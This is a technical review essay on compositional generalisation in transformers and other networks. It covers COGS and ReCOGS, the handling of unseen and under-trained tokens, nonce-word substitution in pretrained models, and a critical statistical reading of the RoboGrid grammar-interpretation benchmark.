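COGS is supposed to test whether a network understands a sentence, but it scores only whether the output exactly matches one logical form. Wu, Manning and Potts showed how much the choice of form affects scores by changing the form while keeping its meaning.

Their simplest change was to delete the "x" and the underscore from names like "x_4", leaving the number. On sentences whose object was a name the network had seen only in isolation, a transformer improved from 62.4% to 81.1%, though the change would make no difference to a person who understood the sentence. They suspect the network had been relying on frequencies. In the training data, a comma is followed by "x" 44,846 times but by "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times, so after a comma the network strongly favours "x" even where a name belongs.

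This change helped little with new structures, but a different one greatly improved performance on deeper nesting. In COGS, a deeper sentence is always longer. Variables are numbered by word position, so a longer sentence needs numbers that the network has never used. Wu and colleagues therefore joined some of the training sentences end to end, renumbered the words and connected the logical forms. The new examples were longer but no more deeply nested than the originals, like the flat six-word strings that would separate length from depth in the dax language. After training on up to 3,072 of these examples, both transformers and LSTMs handled new depths far better than any previously published system.

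This is the best evidence that a well-known failure on recursion was mostly caused by length. It also helps explain why the networks stopped early, since they had learned where answers usually end. But the nesting in COGS is easy. In "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", each new clause comes at the end of the one that contains it, so the network never has to store a noun until a distant verb appears, as it does with centre embedding. Kim and Linzen point out that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could process these sentences.

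Performance was harder to improve on the test with "The cake on the table burned". The numbering was again part of the difficulty, because phrases attached to objects come late in the sentence and so always have high numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front and inserted the filler word "um" in some sentences, so that the phrases also appeared with low numbers. This raised the transformer's score from 0% to 20.5% and the LSTM's to 8.7%.

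Adding sentences like "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" raised them further, to 24.7% and 54.9%. When these new phrases used the same label in the logical form as "on the table", the scores rose to 82.7% and 88.7%. This last step is more than a change of format, though, because "A leaf painting the spaceship" is a subject with a phrase attached to it, the structure that the original training set withheld.

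ReCOGS, the revised benchmark from this work, doesn't include those sentences. It also gives the variables random numbers and accepts any answer that is correct up to a consistent renaming of the variables. The random numbers made the task harder in one respect, since networks had been using the word positions as a guide. On modified subjects, LSTMs averaged 13.4% and transformers 4.5%.

Changing the format can also make a test too easy. Networks scored much better on an earlier version of COGS that removed all the variables. But that version represented "A zebra needs to walk" as a zebra needing a zebra to walk, and the second zebra could be a different one. Wu and colleagues conclude that some of the improvement was illusory, because understanding the sentence includes keeping track of who is who.

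### Learning what kind of word "Paula" is

Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, set out to explain why new words are so much easier than modified subjects. In the new-word task, which they call GenPROPER, the network is trained on "Paula" only in isolation, together with its logical form, and must then interpret it as a subject and as an object. The test with phrases attached to subjects is called GenPP. Their transformer, trained from scratch on ReCOGS, scored 92% on GenPROPER and 1% on GenPP.

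In GenPROPER, "Paula" never appears in a sentence during training, but its logical form has the same shape as those of other names, which appear throughout the training data. To test whether the network uses this similarity, Jabbar and colleagues gave "Paula" a logical form shaped like that of a verb. Accuracy fell from 92% to 3% when "Paula" was the subject, and from 81% to 19% when it was the object. The embedding of "Paula" also became less similar to those of the other names.

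The altered clue was misleading as well as unhelpful. A learner who reasons well from the evidence would also start to treat "Paula" as a verb, so the collapse is not a failure to generalise. If anything, it shows the network inferring a word's category from the form of a single entry, which is close to what Marcus thought such networks could not do, although the network still needs an entry for each new word.

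The inference is useful only if the network has learned which positions names can fill. When Jabbar and colleagues removed every name from subject position during training, accuracy on "Paula" as a subject fell to 22%. Accuracy for objects also fell, to 40%, although the training data had plenty of examples of names as objects. They argue that GenPP is difficult for the same reason. Its training data excludes every phrase of the relevant kind from subjects, so nothing in the data shows that subjects can have such phrases.

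On their account, GenPP is unfair in Geiger and colleagues' sense, because a grammar that allows modified objects but not modified subjects fits the training set. Jabbar and colleagues added training sentences in which phrases with "beside" modify the subject, while phrases with "in" and "on" still modify only objects. Accuracy on GenPP rose from 4% to 87%. T5, a transformer that had already trained on ordinary English, reached 76% without these examples.

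Researchers disagree about whether a learner should be expected to manage without them. In 2024, Kim and Smolensky taught people a small invented language in which adjectives modified only objects, and the participants extended the pattern to subjects more often than chance. Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults already have a lifetime of experience with language, so the result doesn't show what a network with random weights should do. Kim and Smolensky had tried to rule out help from English by using a meaning that English does not express in this way, but participants may not have understood the sentences as intended.

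Children's experience is closer to the "beside" condition than to the original test. Kim and Linzen searched a collection of speech to children and found only 13 sentences with modified subjects, against more than 100 with modified objects. Because children do hear some modified subjects, a score of zero on GenPP is weak evidence about whether a network trained from scratch could learn such a structure from input like a child's.

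### A transformer program written by hand

A trained network's failure leaves open whether any transformer could do the task. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) answers this for the version of ReCOGS that keeps the original numbering by word position. It presents a solution written by hand in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer and whose programs can in principle be turned into a transformer's weights.

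The program contains 19 flat patterns, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb and another noun phrase. It compares the sentence with all of them, writes the next symbol of the logical form, and repeats until the logical form is complete. Extra instructions deal with attached phrases and with clauses introduced by "that". The program got every sentence right in every test, including both depth tests, except the one on modified subjects, where it scored 92.2%.

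So a transformer can represent a solution to this task, at least up to the lengths and depths that the program allows. This rules out the broadest explanation for why networks trained on ReCOGS might fail, that the architecture cannot represent a solution, but only for this small fragment of English.

The program succeeds on the depth tests without a recursive rule. It never builds a tree or puts one phrase inside another of the same kind, and it handles an extra clause by running its loop a few more times. A trained network could do the same, so a perfect score on the depth tests in COGS or ReCOGS would not show that it had learned recursion.

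The lexical results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Bruns supplied a table of every word's possible parts of speech, including the words that COGS treats as new. The program therefore doesn't have to work out that "Paula" is a name. Bruns assumes that a network could learn an equivalent table, which is plausible, but for a word with a single exposure example, learning the entry is most of the task.

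The program doesn't show how a network would find such a solution by training. Bruns shows that 21 sentences of kinds found in the training data are enough to supply patterns covering the grammar, but someone who already knew the answer chose those patterns. Many other settings of a transformer's weights would fit the training set equally well. Wu and colleagues' trained transformer scored 19.7% on modified subjects in this version of the task. Making the network deeper doesn't seem to be enough. Bruns cites a 2024 experiment by Petty and others in which transformers with up to 32 layers still scored near zero on the structural cases in COGS.

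Writing the program did suggest what the trained networks were doing wrong. In "The cake on the table burned", the noun just before the verb is "table". A program that looks for a noun next to the verb will output that the table burned, so Bruns had to add a rule that ignores nouns after a preposition. He predicted that trained transformers would make the mistake this rule prevents, and that mistake accounted for 96% of their errors in the category he examined. This suggests that the networks had learned flat patterns without this rule, which is a more specific diagnosis than saying that they lack structure.

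### New structures after the repairs

By 2023, models routinely scored high on the lexical cases of COGS, but its three structural cases were too few to show what models still could not do. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) added 17 more, with relative clauses, questions and centre embedding. Six of these test nesting depth. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) still treats SLOG as the standard test.

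Centre embedding is the most important case here because it places several nouns before their verbs, which is harder to handle with longer training examples or a loop over flat patterns. Pre-training a model to rearrange sentence structure appears to help. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports that two versions of such training improved T5's accuracy on centre embedding at depth 5 or more by 8 and 14 percentage points. However, T5 had already trained on a great deal of English, and the experiment used logical forms without variables, the kind of format that Wu and colleagues had criticised in COGS.

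The strongest results have come from systems other than plain transformers. The AM-Parser, which uses a neural network and hand-written rules for combining meanings, scored 70.8% on SLOG. Zichao Wei's *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) presents a system that learns its rules from data. It is a neural cellular automaton, a row or grid of cells that repeatedly update themselves based on their neighbours' states. It averaged 67.3% over ten runs, and its scores varied much less than the AM-Parser's.

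Wei's result weakens the idea that a model can handle new structures only if a programmer writes the rules. Its implications for transformers are less clear, because a cellular automaton applies the same update repeatedly, so its design already favours rules that work the same way at every level. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer and has to learn from its training data that a clause inside another clause follows the same rules as the outer one.

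## What a transformer does with a token it never saw in training

Even the sparsest lexical tests in COGS give the network one example of each new word, but an unseen token comes with no examples. Suppose a transformer has learned the rules of the dax language perfectly, and an experimenter then gives it a sentence containing "blick", a single token in its vocabulary that never occurred in the training text. The transformer may fail for reasons unrelated to the rules it learned.

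### What training does to an absent token

On the input side, training fits a token's embedding only when the token occurs, so the embedding of "blick" keeps its random starting values. Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, so the embedding drifts towards zero. Either way, the embedding doesn't indicate that "blick" is a noun, and the later layers were never trained to process it.

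On the output side, training does change an absent token, and in an unhelpful direction. To predict the next token, the model turns the text so far into a vector φ and multiplies it by each token's unembedding W to get that token's score. In ordinary gradient descent, each step changes the unembedding of token *i* by

```
change in W_i = −η × [ average of (p_i − y_i) × φ  +  λ × W_i ]
```

Here p_i is the probability that the model gave to token *i*, y_i is 1 if that token came next and 0 otherwise, η is the step size and λ is the weight decay strength. The average runs over the training examples. For "dax", y_i is sometimes 1, and those examples raise its score in suitable contexts. For "blick", y_i is always 0, so every example subtracts a small multiple of φ and lowers its score in texts like the training text. The model learns, reasonably given the data, that "blick" never comes next.

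Where the embedding and unembedding are the same, the changes that lower the output score of "blick" also alter how the model reads it.

Released language models contain such tokens by accident. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is often built from different text than the model trains on, so its vocabulary can include strings that hardly ever appear in the training data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for these tokens by inspecting embeddings, then tested the candidates with repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. Repeating a token takes no grammar, so a model that fails this test has a problem with the token itself. They confirmed 14 under-trained tokens in Pythia 6.7B and 556 in Llama 3 8B, and the usual share was between 0.1% and 1% of the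 vocabulary. One of these tokens, "SolidGoldMagikarp", appeared in both GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer.

### Same or different

A model can judge a string without outputting the new token. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) studied how transformers handle unseen symbols in this easier case in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* Their template tasks use strings with placeholders called wildcards. Within one string, each wildcard always stands for the same symbol, and different wildcards stand for different symbols.

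In the simplest task, the correct answer is +1 if two symbols match (the template αα) and −1 if they differ (the template αβ). A network might train on AA and BB, which get +1, and AB, which gets −1. The test is whether it then gives +1 to CC and −1 to CD, although neither C nor D appeared in training.

Let X be a table with one row for each position in the string and one column for each symbol in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of its symbol and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying X by its transpose gives the matrix XXᵀ, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if positions *i* and *j* hold the same symbol and 0 if they don't:

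```
AA and CC:   1 1        AB and CD:   1 0
             1 1                     0 1
```

The matrix shows which positions hold the same symbol but not what that symbol is, so AA and CC have the same matrix. A transformer can use this information because attention compares positions in pairs.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide transformer can learn any task of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn), its error on a string x that fits template z is at most

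```
|f(x) − f*(z)|  ≤  C √(log(1/δ) / n)  +  C √(1/ρ)
```

Here f(x) is the network's answer, f*(z) is the correct one, n is the number of training strings, and c and C are constants that don't depend on n or ρ. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol fills a slot in any one template. If training fills αβ evenly from 100 symbols, each symbol appears in 2% of those strings and ρ is 50. Quadrupling both n and ρ halves the bound. Adding strings built from the same few symbols reduces only the first term, so the bound doesn't guarantee a small error for a large training set with a small vocabulary.

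The proof concerns a one-layer transformer in which only the final layer is trained and all other weights stay random. The output of such a network for a new string in effect depends on the string's similarity to the training strings. CC shares no symbol with AA or AB, but the transformer can still compute a higher similarity to AA because their matrices match. In a fully connected network, which has no attention, similarity in this setting depends on how many positions hold the same symbol in both strings. CC and CD have no such positions in common with any training string, so the network gives them the same output. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also prove more generally that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols however much data they train on. This later proof supports Marcus's argument, while the theorem about transformers shows where the argument stops applying.

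In experiments, they trained small transformers in the usual way on programs such as "α=1; β=−1; print(α)" and tested them with new variable names. Errors fell as the training set and its stock of names grew, but the networks needed a surprising amount of data for such a simple task. A one-parameter change to each attention head reduced the amount. An attention head compares positions by means of a trained matrix, the product W_K W_Qᵀ. Adding a trainable number *a* times the identity matrix I gives

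```
X (W_K W_Qᵀ + aI) Xᵀ  =  X W_K W_Qᵀ Xᵀ  +  a XXᵀ
```

so the head gets the matching information directly and only has to learn how much weight to give it. (Inside a real network, the rows of X are embeddings, so XXᵀ records matches clearly only if different tokens have clearly different embeddings.) On several template tasks, this change cut the data needed by about a factor of ten.

*When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) extended the theorem to tasks where the network picks one of several fixed labels. It found that ρ does not fully account for the effect of symbols that training strings happen to share. A shared symbol can mislead the network into treating two strings alike. Two αβ strings drawn evenly from ten symbols share at least one symbol 38% of the time, compared with 4% for 100 symbols. But the damage also depends on whether the overlaps are spread thinly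 or concentrated in a few strings, and whether they link strings with the same answer or different ones. Networks trained on two sets with the same ρ may therefore generalise differently, so reporting only the vocabulary size leaves out part of the explanation for a failure.

These theorems show that transformers can handle unseen symbols in some tasks, but they don't extend to grammar in general. Any symbol can fill a wildcard, whereas "dax" can fill the noun slot in "blick zup" and "fep" can't, and no pattern of repetition within the string reveals that. The templates in a task also have a fixed length, so each new depth of nesting would be a new template, and the theorems don't cover templates missing from the training data.

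### Copying a symbol that never occurred

In a translation task, the model also has to write the new word. Boix-Adserà and colleagues reduced this to a template, α, whose answer is also α. A network trains on A → A, B → B and C → C, and then has to map D to D.

They analysed a network with a single attention layer that uses the same weights for embedding and unembedding. As the number of embedding dimensions grows, the rate at which its loss on D falls at the start of training approaches zero, even though its training loss falls at a normal rate. Learning to copy A changes the weights along the direction of A's embedding. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to one another, so the network learns to copy A, B and C individually, with almost no effect on D. The proof covers only the first moments of training in a tiny model, so it doesn't show that a trained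 transformer can never copy an unseen token. In their experiments, though, copying did get worse as the number of dimensions grew.

The repair again takes one number per head. The matrix W_V W_Oᵀ determines what a head passes on from the positions it attends to, and adding *b* times the identity gives

```
X (W_V W_Oᵀ + bI)  =  X W_V W_Oᵀ  +  bX
```

The extra term passes on the token's own embedding unchanged. Because *b* is the same for every token, a value learned from A, B and C also works for D. With this change, the loss on D falls from the start. Putting both numbers in every head of GPT-2 adds 288 parameters to its 117 million. A GPT-2 trained from scratch with these numbers also predicted Wikipedia text slightly better, with perplexity on one standard collection falling from 16.83 to 16.40.

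### When unseen tokens become alike

The copying task has only one unseen symbol at a time. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found a further problem when there are several. They trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?", with up to 20 statements and 40 rules. Before answering, the models wrote out their reasoning one rule at a time. Each statement was a single token, drawn from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600. The researchers kept another 100 tokens out of training and used them in the tests, either for the statement being asked about or for every statement in the problem.

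All the models did well with familiar tokens, but the standard transformer failed as soon as one token was unseen. In one problem, the statements were adjectives, "enchanting" was true, and under one rule it implied the unseen token. In its written reasoning, the model changed the rule to "If enchanting then perfect", continued from there, and wrongly answered no. Most of its other errors were also a "no" where the right answer was "yes". The model still took a fact, applied what it treated as a rule and added the conclusion to its list of facts, but it didn't write the unseen token. Scoring only the final answers would have made this look like a failure of logic.

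Lazić and colleagues then added copy attention, a set of extra heads that send the embedding of an attended token straight to the output. This is close to the *b* repair but keeps copying separate from the other heads. Models with copy attention could handle a single unseen token, provided the training vocabulary was diverse. Those with 600 or more statement tokens all succeeded early in training, but only the model with 9,600 still succeeded at the end. When every statement was unseen, copy attention failed at every vocabulary size.

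The likely reason, at least in part, is that the unseen tokens had become nearly identical. No unseen token is ever the right answer, so training pushes the unembeddings of all of them in almost the same direction. For ordinary gradient descent, Lazić and colleagues prove that after each step the distance between the unembeddings of two unseen tokens satisfies

```
new distance  ≤  (1 − λη + η r² p) × old distance
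```

where *r* is the greatest length φ can have and *p* is the highest probability that the model gives to either token on any training example. A model that fits its data well makes *p* tiny. Once r²p is smaller than λ, every step brings the two tokens closer together.

Weight decay makes the collapse worse, but in their experiments, which used the more common AdamW optimiser, unseen tokens became similar even without weight decay. This could happen if training adds the same vector to each unseen token's vector. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of 0. Adding the same vector of length 3, at right angles to each, raises it to 0.9. The distance between them doesn't change, but their difference is now small compared with what they share. In models that use the same weights for reading and writing tokens, the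 unseen tokens then look alike in the input too, so the model processes a problem about blicks and glorps as if both words meant the same thing.

The theorem about template tasks avoids this problem because its network never trains its embeddings and outputs a number. Lazić and colleagues got a similar benefit by freezing the embeddings at their random starting values. All their models could then handle problems made entirely of unseen tokens, and those with copy attention did so more accurately or with a smaller training vocabulary. Resetting the embeddings to new random values every 100 steps also worked, given copy attention or enough diversity. When the resets stopped after the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps, the standard transformer lost the ability, but the models with copy attention kept it at all but the smallest vocabulary.

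That last result complicates the explanation, because the unseen tokens in those models collapsed again, to a cosine of about 0.9. The models apparently attended sharply enough to use the small differences that remained. More oddly, freezing only the statement tokens worked less well than freezing all the embeddings, which Lazić and colleagues say needs further investigation. There are probably other obstacles besides collapse.

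Freezing the embeddings made prediction of ordinary text considerably worse, so it is no solution for a general language model, and the problem remains in models that people use. Google's Gemma 3 models reserve 99 unused tokens for later purposes. In the instruction-tuned 1B model, the average cosine similarity between these tokens' embeddings is 0.78, against 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the 27B model it is 0.24, against 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B model on logic problems, it reached about 90% accuracy within 500 steps when adjectives or letters stood for statements, but needed about 5,000 steps with unused tokens. They suggest collapse as a possible cause, but the comparison can't establish this, because the model had also already been trained on the adjectives and letters.

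Experimenters who add new tokens to a trained model can accidentally make those tokens hard for the model to tell apart. According to *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026), the standard practice is to give every new token the average embedding of the existing vocabulary. The new tokens therefore start with identical embeddings, and fine-tuning doesn't fully separate them.

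### An ability that appears and fades

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models can work out what an unseen token is from its context. They call this ability structural in-context learning and test for it by replacing a word's embedding with random numbers. If the model still does the task, it cannot be relying on anything stored about that word.

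One study used the MultiBERTs, retrained versions of BERT with saved copies from many stages of training. The test sentences had the form "The *noun* is *adjective*", with random vectors in both slots, much like "the gluck is wug". The study used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to identify the noun. Early in the models' training, the probe did well on the random vectors, but by the end its accuracy had fallen to chance. Tests on sentences such as "The happy is dog" confirmed that the models' internal activity at first reflected a word's position and later reflected the part of speech the word usually has.

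Collapse cannot explain this loss, because the test used new random vectors that were not part of training. The loss may instead come from clustering in the embeddings of familiar words. In a small network trained on an artificial version of the task, the embeddings for nouns and adjectives moved into two clusters, far from the random vectors, and the network lost the ability to handle unseen tokens as the clusters formed. Once the embedding gives a word's category, the later layers no longer need to infer it from the sentence. In most versions of the training data, the network could still use context for familiar words after it had lost the ability for unseen ones. So a model that fails on random vectors at the end of training may still have learned to use sentence structure, and may even still be using it.

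To preserve accuracy on unseen tokens, Anand and colleagues reset all the embeddings every 1,000 steps. Accuracy stayed near perfect because the network could never depend on an embedding for long, but the network could also no longer store anything about particular words. When they reset the embeddings only during an early part of training, the network memorised common words and worked out rare and unseen ones from context. Stronger weight decay did little or nothing for unseen tokens.

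GPT-2 large had to complete "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", where X was an unseen token and Y and Z were letters. Its accuracy was 0.02. Anand and colleagues then fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, each time replacing about a tenth of the tokens with random embeddings and restoring the originals afterwards. Accuracy with unseen tokens rose to 0.927, while accuracy with a letter in place of X fell only slightly, from 0.933 to 0.923. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy with unseen tokens far below chance.

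The 0.02 is harder to interpret. The score compares the probability of Z with that of Y, so a score this low means the model strongly preferred Y. But Y is also a valid answer, though it only repeats the premise "All X are Y". The model may have recognised the unseen token and repeated what followed it the first time. It may also have favoured Y because Y occurs twice in the prompt. The fine-tuning clearly brought unseen tokens into line with letters, but the low starting score isn't good evidence that the model couldn't use X at all. The unseen token did not have to appear in the answer, so a suppressed output score for X did not cause the low result.

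### Networks that can't rely on names

A network trained on tokens whose meanings keep changing has to use context from the start, as in Lake and Baroni's practice episodes. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) looks inside a transformer trained this way. Its 16 symbols stood for elements of small algebraic systems called groups, and their meanings changed in every sequence. The model had to use facts such as "dc = c" to complete others. It did so almost perfectly, even when it couldn't copy the answer from an earlier fact.

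Where copying was possible, a single attention head did most of it. Todd and colleagues transplanted the head's activity from a sequence with a copyable answer into one without. This raised the probability of the correct symbol by 0.91 on average, while transplanting any other head's activity raised it by at most 0.08. The head copied whatever symbol it attended to, including wrong answers the researchers had planted. This is a general copying mechanism, unlike the list of separate copies that Boix-Adserà and colleagues describe. But all 16 symbols had well-trained embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the head would copy a symbol that was absent from training.

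Other researchers remove the difference between seen and unseen tokens. In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang (2023) gave each token a random vector that stays the same within a sequence but changes between sequences, so every token is new in each sequence. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) built a transformer for which renaming the variables in the input provably renames them the same way in the output and changes nothing else. It processes the input once for each variable, marking that variable as "this one" and all the rest as "another", then combines the results. After training on logical formulas with up to five variables, it solved 95% of a test set with longer formulas and up to ten variables. It needs more computation as the number of variables grows, and it cannot produce a variable that is absent from the input.

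Neither design would be enough by itself for a grammar, because words, unlike logical variables, are interchangeable only within a category. The network would still have to infer from the sentence that "blick" is a noun.

Işık and Li also show that sensitivity to names need not produce wrong answers. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 logical formulas and asked for values that made each one true. It got 99.73% right. When they renamed the variables in five-variable formulas, it almost never gave the same solution under the new names. Most such formulas have many solutions, and the names influenced which one it found.

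### Untrained tokens and invented spellings

Success with an untrained token is more informative than failure. If a model uses the token correctly, it can't have relied on stored knowledge of that word, so success is strong evidence of a rule that applies beyond familiar items. A failure might mean that the model lacks the rule, but it might equally mean that the model cannot interpret the token, cannot tell it from other new tokens, or does not output it. Before concluding that the rule is missing, an experimenter should check that the model can repeat the token and tell two new tokens apart. It also helps to check whether the failure remains when the model only has to answer yes or no, without writing the token. Fitting the token's embedding to an example sentence first, as Kim and Smolensky did, also reduces this ambiguity.

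A defender of Marcus could fairly call the need for a well-formed embedding a limitation of the whole system, since a true rule over variables applies to any item. But the human experiments don't test whether people meet that standard. The new syllables in Marcus's infant experiment were still ordinary speech sounds, whereas an untrained token is more like a noise that a listener can't recognise as speech.

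A nonce word typed into a present-day language model is much closer to the infants' syllables. The model usually receives "blick" as fragments that appeared often in training, both as inputs and as outputs to predict. A failure with "blick" therefore can't be due to collapse or to a token that training has suppressed, and evidence about untrained tokens doesn't explain it.

Models can also struggle with new words spelled out in familiar letters. Lazić and colleagues also trained models on logic problems whose statements were strings of letters, each a familiar token. The models handled new strings well at the lengths they had trained on, but did worse when a string was one letter longer. Models trained on strings of up to two or three letters tended to cut the longer ones short. Those trained on strings of up to four or five letters did worse when two strings began with the same letters.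 Nonce words in a test of grammar should therefore be short and begin with different letters.

Familiar fragments also carry associations that an untrained token lacks. The ending "-ness" suggests that "blickness" is a noun, so a model may get the right answer from the ending alone.

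## Replacing familiar words with invented ones in pretrained models

Kim and Linzen kept "hedgehog" out of object position throughout the COGS training data. That is enough control for a network that starts from random weights, but a pretrained model's earlier training text probably included sentences about people feeding and rescuing hedgehogs. Its score could therefore reflect either an ability to extend a new word to new positions or memory of how English speakers use "hedgehog".

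### Held-out words that were not new

In 2022, Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky argued that this uncontrolled exposure makes pretrained models look better at generalising than they are. They replaced words in COGS with invented strings, which were either random lowercase letters or pronounceable sequences of alternating consonants and vowels. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) extended the experiment to SCAN's "turn left" test and to GeoQuery, a set of human-written geography questions that a model translates into database queries.

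The pretrained models were T5 and BART, both from around 2020. With the original words, T5 scored 82.9% on the COGS generalisation tests and BART 78.6%, compared with 56.1% for a transformer trained from scratch. With invented words, the pretrained models' scores fell sharply, while those of the networks trained from scratch did not. This is expected because a network trained from scratch typically starts with a random embedding for every word, so it has no more initial information about "hedgehog" than about a string of random letters.

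The fall shows that the original scores depended on familiar words, but it has two possible causes. T5 may have lost knowledge that it should never have had in a fair test. The task may also have become harder, because T5 now had to read a meaningless string in several fragments and reproduce it exactly in the answer. Results from the networks trained from scratch can't separate these explanations if those networks treat each word as a single unit and never have to spell anything. One of the modified datasets was an ordinary random split of GeoQuery, which isn't designed to test new combinations, so a fall there would point to difficulty with the invented words themselves.

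Changing the words also changed which models looked best. Sun and colleagues measured how similarly two tests rank six kinds of model, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Repeating a test with different random seeds gave an average of 0.76. Agreement between the original and reworded versions was only 0.54 to 0.69 for GeoQuery and COGS, and 0.29 or less for SCAN, although scores on that SCAN test also varied a lot between seeds.

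Prior exposure does not explain all of the benefit of pretraining. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on non-English text, or even only on computer code, significantly improved generalisation on the English-language benchmarks SCAN and COGS. (Code contains many English words, so this control is imperfect.) Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made generalisation worse. Exposure also does not guarantee success. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, T5 scored 95.0% on SCAN's "jump" test and BART scored 0.4%, although "jump" surely appeared many times in both models' pretraining data.

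### Alien keywords in a robot language

These experiments left the models to work out from examples what the new words were. Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, gave models a grammar instead. Their benchmark, RoboGrid, dates from April 2026. Each prompt defines a small programming language for a robot that moves around a grid and picks up objects. The language is recursive, since loops and conditionals can contain further loops and conditionals. Its keywords are either ordinary English words or "alien" strings:

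```
Ordinary            Alien
LOOP:  "repeat"     LOOP:  "v_takv"
TIMES: "times"      TIMES: "v_gqge"
IF:    "when"       IF:    "v_abgh"
```

The three tasks are to judge whether a program is grammatical, to write any program that brings the robot to a given final state, and to translate detailed instructions into code with the same nesting. Li and colleagues score the programs on three increasingly strict tests: whether the program obeys the grammar, whether it also leaves the robot in the right state, and whether its structure exactly matches the instructions. If the instructions call for ((4 × 4) + 3) repetitions and the model writes 19, the program passes the second test but fails the third.

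The main experiment used alien keywords, a maximum nesting depth of 10 and 200 items per task. The models were all from 2025 and could reason before answering. The table gives percentages for seven of the ten:

| Model | Judging: correct | Goal: valid syntax | Goal: right state | Instructions: valid syntax | Instructions: right state | Instructions: same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.0 | 100 | 96.5 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
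| GPT-5-mini | 83.5 | 100 | 90.0 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| GLM4.7 | 65.0 | 74.5 | 68.5 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.0 | 96.0 | 76.5 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 95.5 | 60.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Mimo-V2-flash | 79.5 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.0 | 62.5 | 58.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models rely on familiar keywords to guess what a program does, and that they struggle with "pure symbolic induction" without them. The table can't support that conclusion, because it only reports results with alien keywords. If anything, the results on the goal task are evidence against it. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini always wrote valid programs on that task, which used the same kind of alien vocabulary, but they produced invalid code about a third of the time when they had to reproduce nested instructions. The goal task specifies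 only the robot's final position, direction and inventory, so a model can often solve it with a few simple commands and no nesting.

GPT-5-mini's 6.0% for matching structure also looks worse than it probably is, since 93.1% of its valid programs left the robot in the right state. Li and colleagues list working out the arithmetic in advance as a typical error, and a model that often did this would get this pattern of scores. It would break the prompt's instruction to use exactly the same nesting, but it would not have misunderstood the language.

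### Is the gap bigger than chance?

The evidence about alien words comes from a separate comparison with a single model, Mimo-V2-flash, on the instruction task at depth 10:

| Keywords | Valid syntax | Right state | Same structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 21.5% | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Ordinary | 24.5% | 21.5% | 10.5% |

With 200 items, 21.5% is 43 valid programs and 24.5% is 49. The standard error measures how much the difference between two such percentages would typically vary by chance:

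```
√(0.215 × 0.785 / 200  +  0.245 × 0.755 / 200)  ≈  0.042
```

The gap of 3 percentage points is therefore about 0.7 standard errors. It would have to exceed about 8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The data are consistent with anything from ordinary keywords helping by 11 points to their hurting by 5. The gaps on the other two measures are about 1.0 and 0.5 standard errors. Reliably detecting a true difference of 3 points would take roughly 3,000 items with each kind of keyword.

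This calculation treats the two sets of programs as independent. If Li and colleagues used the same 200 programs in both conditions, a paired comparison could be more sensitive, but a net difference of six would be significant only if no program had changed in the opposite direction.

So the comparison doesn't show that alien words made a difference, though it can't rule out a moderate effect. It was also poorly suited to detecting one, because Mimo-V2-flash failed on about three quarters of the programs even with ordinary keywords, and whatever caused those failures could easily hide an effect of vocabulary. A comparison at depth 2 would have been more informative.

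The effect of depth is much clearer. With alien keywords throughout, Mimo-V2-flash wrote valid code for 42.0% of the instructions at depth 2, 21.5% at depth 10 and 10.0% at depth 20. The share with the right structure fell from 39.0% to 9.0% and then to 0.5%. The drop in valid syntax from depth 2 to depth 20 is nearly eight standard errors. Requiring an "else" branch in every conditional also reduced valid syntax at depth 10, from 21.5% to 13.0%, a barely significant drop. However, greater depth and extra branches both tend to make the code longer, and Li and colleagues did not control for length.

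At depth 2, nearly 93% of the valid programs had exactly the right structure, so when the model wrote grammatical code, it almost always knew what the alien words did. At depth 20, only 5% of its valid programs had the right structure. Worked examples in the prompt made no useful difference at depth 10, where 21.5% of programs had valid syntax without examples and 21.0% did with five. If unfamiliar words had been the main problem, seeing them in use should have helped.

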